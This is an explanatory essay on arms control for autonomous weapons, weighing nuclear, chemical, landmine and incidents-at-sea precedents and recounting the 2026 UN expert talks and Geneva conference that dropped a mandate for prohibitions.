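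A plant that starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280 should end with 1,020. If inspectors measure 995, then 25 kilograms are missing, apart from measurement errors. This check works because removing uranium reduces the amount left at the plant. It wouldn't work for targeting software, because an engineer can copy the software to 10,000 drones and still have the original file.

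Inspectors could count data centre chips in a similar way, although the count would not show what the chips were doing. They would have no realistic hope of counting the small, widely sold processors in drones.

The IAEA's other work would be easier for an AI agency to copy. The IAEA writes safety standards, trains officials and sends experts to review how countries regulate their nuclear power stations. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries agreed to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. An AI agency could collect reports of autonomous weapons that attacked the wrong target, and help smaller countries test weapons before buying them. Armies would be reluctant to report their failures, but some might report them confidentially if they learned about other countries' failures in return.

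Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT also got help with civilian nuclear power, which was hard to get otherwise. An AI agency would struggle to match that bargain, because anyone can already download a capable AI model without promising anything.

Countries founded the IAEA in 1957, but it got its main inspection job only after they agreed on the NPT. An AI agency without an agreed rule to enforce could do useful technical work but could not limit autonomous weapons.

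### Lasers, mines and chemicals

Nuclear weapons are not the only precedent, and for drones they may not be the best one.

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban has largely held without inspectors, probably because armies had little need for such weapons and many people considered blinding especially cruel. It still allows lasers that measure distance and guide bombs, which shows that governments can ban one use of a widely used technology. But autonomous drones have much greater military value than blinding lasers, and armies are already buying them.

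More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines and destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty still stigmatized mines, and for many years even some countries outside it used or exported fewer. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, nearly the same words that the ICRC now proposes for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes mines, so most countries have already banned one kind of them.

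The Mine Ban Treaty has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided in 2025 to leave it because they thought mines might help stop a Russian attack. If countries are prepared to take back a weapon they had given up, they may be even less willing to give up drones they see working in Ukraine every day.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the nuclear model because it has a permanent inspection agency. It also covers a dual-use technology, since ordinary factories use many of the relevant chemicals. Members declare their chemicals and plants, and inspectors visit and take samples. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles. Syria, however, kept using chemical weapons after joining. The convention shows that inspectors can work in a large civilian industry without shutting it down, but they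 need something physical to sample.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have drawn heavily on these treaties. After talks failed in 2021, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, compared the need for new law with the origins of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) that the earlier campaigns are imperfect models. A mine or a blinding laser is a recognisable object, while autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have. Autonomous weapons are also harder to explain, and their expected military benefits are greater. Rosert and Sauer therefore favour a requirement for human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon.

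Their point about objects fits the two drones well, because a photograph could not show the public which one is forbidden. Landmine campaigners could show people who had lost their legs and say what had injured them, but someone injured by a drone may never find out whether a person or software chose the target.

### Rules for avoiding accidents

Horowitz suggests a more modest model, the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships had been following each other dangerously closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming their guns. It did not limit the number of ships or what they carried. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

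Horowitz would like an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to give countries a forum for sharing information about the machine learning systems their militaries deploy. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. Governments could add rules such as a minimum distance between crewed and uncrewed ships, or a radio signal that identifies an uncrewed ship.

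This agreement would avoid most of the verification problem. A captain can see whether a drone boat has come too close without knowing who or what is steering it. Both sides also benefit from avoiding accidental battles, so they have less reason to cheat than under a treaty that takes away a useful weapon.

An incidents agreement would do less in a real crisis. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, although both countries had signed such an agreement. It also would not protect civilians in a war that a government had chosen to fight. It could reduce the danger of the fast, unintended fighting that Altmann and Sauer describe, but it would not settle whether machines should be allowed to kill.

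### The nuclear taboo and the norm against autonomous killing

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 partly because leaders came to see their use as morally unacceptable. She says fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, for example, even though its opponent had none.

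The public may find nuclear use more acceptable than she suggests. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers from dying in a ground invasion. Perhaps the taboo mainly restrains leaders, or perhaps deterrence and habit do more than the taboo to prevent nuclear use.

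The norm against letting machines kill people is much weaker than the norm against using nuclear weapons. Armies have used mines, homing torpedoes and automatic guns for generations, so there is no unbroken record of restraint to protect. In a 2016 survey experiment, Horowitz found that Americans objected less to autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect American troops or when other countries were developing them.

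A violation would also be hard to detect. Everyone would know if a country broke the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but a strike by a drone that chose its own target looks the same as a strike by a drone whose target was chosen by a person. A government could let its weapons choose targets for months without admitting it, and by the time anyone proved it, other countries might be doing the same.

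A narrower norm might be easier to keep. Many people who accept an automatic gun that shoots down missiles would be horrified by a drone that searches a town for men of a certain age. That distinction depends on the target rather than on a setting inside the drone, which is an argument for the ICRC's proposal to treat weapons that target people separately.

### What the experts agreed in September

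Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

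On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the central definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target and cause death without intervention by the operator.

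An earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new wording meant much the same, but according to EJIL: Talk!, it could cover a looser network, in which different sensors and programs contribute to each strike. The new wording might then cover the headquarters program that commands fifty simple drones, which CSIS wants the Pentagon to count as an autonomous weapon. It could also lead to legal reviews of equipment merely because it might feed information to such a weapon.

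The definition depends on what a system can do, so it may cover both drone A and drone B, which differ only in a setting. Inspectors would not have to tell them apart to know that the instrument applies, but they would still have to find out whether a person had exercised control in a particular attack.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomes the text's statement that complying with the laws of war requires human control and judgment, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But it says that the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on weakening the text. The final version dropped references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the ICRC had called the requirements for predictability and reliability essential, because people cannot control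 a weapon without knowing what it will do. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* adds that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on changes and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

### What the governments want

Four days after the experts finished, diplomats met to prepare for the November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of their meeting, records several governments' reasons.

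Russia said that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It claimed that the weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each country to decide how people should control them. It also opposed moving the talks to another forum.

The United States praised the agreed definition and the text on human judgment, but said that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed several more years of work, with more meetings each year and smaller technical groups, and wanted countries to share how they follow the law in practice. Some of these questions are legitimate, especially the one about modified weapons, but a government that wanted to avoid a treaty could also use them to prolong the expert talks for as long as it wished.

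India wanted the discussions to continue without stigmatising new technology and stressed that countries face different security threats. China supported developing rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria said another round of discussion would settle nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but warned against moving them outside the convention because that could leave out the countries with the most important weapons.

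The ICRC doubts that armies could use autonomous weapons against people in realistic combat without a serious risk of breaking the law, because the weapons would have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons. In a statement before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a binding protocol within a year, before armies come to rely on the weapons.

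In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, but they may not all be ready to sign a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. During the November conference, it counted more than 95 that supported a treaty. A government can easily vote for a resolution without having decided which of its own weapons it would give up.

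### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states supported finishing within one year. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the important phrases in the proposal to show that they had not agreed on them.

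On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was. Supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that countries would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

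Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian, as summarised by RBC-Ukraine, accused Russia of stalling in bad faith but said the American delegation had looked for a text everyone could accept. The United States still did not want a binding treaty, so the two governments may have differed more in their methods than in the result they wanted.

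The same report lists France among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. In September, France had said that the next mandate could be to negotiate, while accepting that others might disagree. France may have changed its position, or the report may have simplified it.

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are due to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. Adopting a protocol would again require consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it.

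The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. The conference's president told reporters the work would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. But the mandate no longer includes the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

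Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start talks without Russia's consent. They could also negotiate one outside the UN, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty told The Guardian that countries can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

Such a treaty would probably have stronger terms, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out. It could still affect them, because companies in member states might refuse to supply parts for forbidden weapons, and allies might not let American forces use those weapons on their territory. Members would also have to decide whether to give up weapons that a hostile neighbour was free to keep. Five countries abandoned the landmine treaty over that question.
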